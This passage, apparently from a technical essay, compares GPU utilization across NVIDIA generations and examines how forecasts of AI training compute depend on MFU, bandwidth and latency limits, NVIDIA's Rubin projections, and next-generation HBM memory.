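The software gap narrows over time but may not close. About two years into the H100's mass deployment, a GPT-3 model trained on it reached 54% utilization in BF16 but only 39.5% in FP8. If Rubin repeats the GB300's 1.5-fold gain over nine months, it will train DeepSeek-V3 at about 4,650 TFLOP/s, or 27% of its FP8 peak, still below the GB300's 33%. A developer who buys each new generation early also spends little time on mature software.

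These causes are hard to separate because fixing one can worsen another. The Megatron Core paper notes that a larger batch makes the GEMMs more efficient but takes more memory and adds communication. For DeepSeek-V3 on Rubin, fixed delays and immature software fit the evidence better than HBM bandwidth does. For dense models in NVFP4, memory traffic and the operations still done in BF16 are both plausible causes, and nobody has published a profile that would distinguish between them.

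### What forecasts of training compute assume

Forecasters usually multiply the number of chips by peak FLOP/s and a constant MFU. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, assumes an MFU of 40%. It projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold per year and the leading company's 3.4-fold. An MFU of 40% was reasonable for H100s in BF16, since Meta reached 38% to 43% with Llama 3.1.

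Applying the same 40% to Rubin gives 1,600 TFLOP/s with the BF16 peak, about half of what Rubin achieved on DeepSeek-V3, and 14,000 TFLOP/s with the NVFP4 peak, about 4.5 times what it achieved. A forecaster who switched from an H100's BF16 peak to Rubin's NVFP4 peak and kept the 40% would count a 35-fold gain per chip, when the measured gain is closer to 8-fold. At 2.25-fold growth per year, a 4.5-fold overcount equals almost two years of growth.

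Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that data center campuses of 1 to 5 GW could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a network of sites across the United States could support runs of up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with power as the first constraint to bind.

NVIDIA says a 100 MW data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU. The table shows what a 180-day training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need.

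| Assumption | TFLOP/s per GPU | Rubin GPUs, millions | Power, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of BF16 peak | 1,600 | 8.0 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 estimate | 3,100 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 40% of FP8 peak | 7,000 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 40% of NVFP4 peak | 14,000 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The run fits on one campus under the NVFP4 assumption, but it needs at least two of the largest campuses that Epoch AI considers at the throughput estimated for DeepSeek-V3. A dense model might achieve higher throughput. If Llama 3.1 405B gained as much from the GB300 to Rubin as the smaller dense models in MLPerf did, it would reach about 5,500 to 5,900 TFLOP/s, or 16% to 17% of the NVFP4 peak.

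Epoch AI's own figures amount to between 1 × 10²⁸ and 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP per gigawatt. Over 180 days, a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs would do 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the DeepSeek-V3 estimate, which is within that range, and 8.7 × 10²⁸ at 40% of the NVFP4 peak, which is above it.

All these numbers are for well-tuned runs. NVIDIA's 608 research jobs on H100s averaged 25% of the BF16 peak. Most of a company's computing is not a single well-tuned run, so a forecast for the whole company should probably assume lower utilization than such runs reach.

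### Data-movement limits on very large runs

The assumption of a constant MFU also becomes harder to defend as runs grow. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph calculate utilization to find how large a three-month run can be before MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

The argument starts from the rule that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the total FLOP grows with the square of the model's size. If the training duration is fixed, the number of GPUs must grow in proportion to the FLOP. The batch size grows much more slowly, because beyond a certain point extra tokens in a step add little information. The layers must also run one after another. Each GPU therefore gets a smaller and smaller piece of every matrix multiplication, until moving the data takes longer than the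 arithmetic.

Network bandwidth sets the smallest block of weights a GPU can work on efficiently, and HBM bandwidth sets the smallest number of tokens. Combining the paper's formulas for the two gives

largest efficient run ∝ (batch size ÷ layers)² × (network bandwidth)⁴ × (HBM bandwidth)² ÷ (peak FLOP/s)⁴

for a fixed number of GPUs per server. Doubling the peak and nothing else would cut the limit 16-fold. The simulated limit for dense models is indeed lower on the H100 (2 × 10²⁸ FLOP) than on the A100 (3 × 10²⁸), because peak rose more than either bandwidth. For sparse models on the H100 it is 7 × 10²⁸. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, but Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ for 2030 is well above all three limits.

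Latency sets a separate limit on the size of a training run, which adding GPUs cannot raise. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds including communication. One step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can have at most 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the largest run possible under these assumptions. Utilization would start to fall at about a ninth of that size.

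Hardware improvements help much more when combined. In the simulations, cutting latency tenfold raised the H100's limit for dense models to 10²⁹ FLOP, and extending NVLink's speed to the whole cluster raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹. Faster growth in batch size would help even more, raising the limit to about 3 × 10³³ in the most optimistic case, but it is uncertain whether training would stay efficient with such large batches.

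The paper predates the 72-GPU racks. With Rubin's specifications, its formulas give bandwidth limits above 10³¹ FLOP in BF16, both between and within racks, so latency would limit training first. In NVFP4, if GPUs still exchange activations and gradients in 16 bits, the bandwidth limit falls to about 10²⁸ FLOP between racks and 5 × 10²⁷ within them. Above that size, an NVFP4 run's MFU would start to drop, though the run would still be at least as fast as one in BF16.

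Because the formula contains fourth powers, these limits are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The paper also leaves out hardware failures and recomputation, so the real limits are probably lower.

### NVIDIA's one-fourth projection

NVIDIA projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin racks as with GB200 racks. No one has tested this, but measured speedups between generations give an estimate. On DeepSeek-V3, the GB300 was 1.28 times as fast as the GB200 in August, and Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300 in November. Multiplying these makes Rubin about 2.5 times as fast as the GB200, so it would need about 40% as many GPUs, rather than 25%. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, which would make Rubin up to 3.1 times as fast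 as the GB200 and lower the share of GPUs needed to as little as 32%.

NVIDIA does not give the model's number of active parameters. If the active share is the same as in DeepSeek-V3, about 550 billion are active and the run takes 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the GB200's August throughput, the run requires about 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which is within the range of the chart in NVIDIA's June datasheet. To match this with a quarter as many GPUs, each Rubin GPU would have to sustain 5,100 TFLOP/s, or 29% of its FP8 peak. At the current estimate of 3,100 TFLOP/s, the run would require about 41,000 Rubin GPUs.

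Better software could close much of this gap. Rubin needs a further 1.65-fold gain, slightly more than the GB300 achieved in nine months. But the GB200 also gained 27% from software over the same period. Measured against the GB200's March result of 1,048 TFLOP/s, Rubin would need only a 1.35-fold gain. With a BF16 baseline, the projection would already be nearly true, since the GB200 reached 857 TFLOP/s in that format.

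The fixed deadline also favours the faster chip. Adding GPUs yields diminishing returns, so a slower chip needs disproportionately more of them to finish on time. In CoreWeave's MLPerf entries, quadrupling the number of GB300s from 2,048 to 8,192 made DeepSeek-V3 training only 2.7 times as fast. With that scaling, a 2.5-fold speed advantage per GPU would cut the number of GPUs needed by a factor of 3.5. But MLPerf runs last only minutes and use small batches. A month-long run can use larger batches and should scale better, so the effect would be smaller.

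In its June datasheet, NVIDIA makes a second claim of a fourfold gain, this time for eight-GPU Rubin servers over B200 servers. The model is DeepSeek-R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA attributes the gain to four times the NVFP4 peak, 1.6 times the memory capacity and twice the NVLink bandwidth. Because the peak also rises fourfold, the claim implies that MFU in NVFP4 did not fall. Four times the B200's April result is 2,930 TFLOP/s, close to what Rubin achieved in racks. To reach that figure, the servers would have to do almost as well as the racks without a 72-GPU NVLink domain, and NVIDIA has since cut the servers' HBM bandwidth by 26%.

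The projection is therefore optimistic for current software but not impossible. For planning a purchase in late 2026, a factor of 2.5 to 3 is better supported.

### Memory after HBM4

The next standard, HBM4E, has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s per stack in Samsung's version, which would raise bandwidth per FLOP unless peak FLOP/s rises as well. NVIDIA is developing its own variant, NVHBM, with a custom base die (the chip at the bottom of the stack). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*, NVHBM offers up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E and takes up less space on the processor. NVIDIA offers it only to companies that build custom chips to connect to NVLink, and has not announced it for its own GPUs.

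The next table gives NVFP4 ridge points for these memories, with Rubin's dense peak of 35 PFLOP/s and with twice that.

| Memory | TB/s | Ridge point, Rubin's peak | Ridge point, twice Rubin's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 8 stacks (Rubin) | 19.2 | 1,823 | 3,646 |
| HBM4E, 8 stacks | 32 | 1,094 | 2,188 |
| NVHBM, 8 stacks | 41.6 | 841 | 1,683 |
| HBM4E, 16 stacks | 64 | 547 | 1,094 |

In March 2025, NVIDIA announced plans for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, with twice Rubin's FP4 peak and 1 TB of HBM4E per package. To keep Rubin's ridge point, such a chip would need 38 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than eight HBM4E stacks provide. With 16 stacks, bandwidth per FLOP would be two thirds higher than Rubin's. Memory capacity would rise 3.5-fold, more than the peak, which may matter more for large MoE models.

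These plans could easily change, as Rubin's did, and finished chips may run their memory below its advertised speed.

More bandwidth would speed up some training runs much more than others. For DeepSeek-V3, the byte counts imply that HBM traffic would take about 9% of training time on Rubin, so raising bandwidth from 19.2 to 32 TB/s would make training about 4% faster. In the BF16-to-NVFP4 example with c at 0.05, where memory-bound work takes a third of the step on Rubin, the same increase would make training 15% faster.
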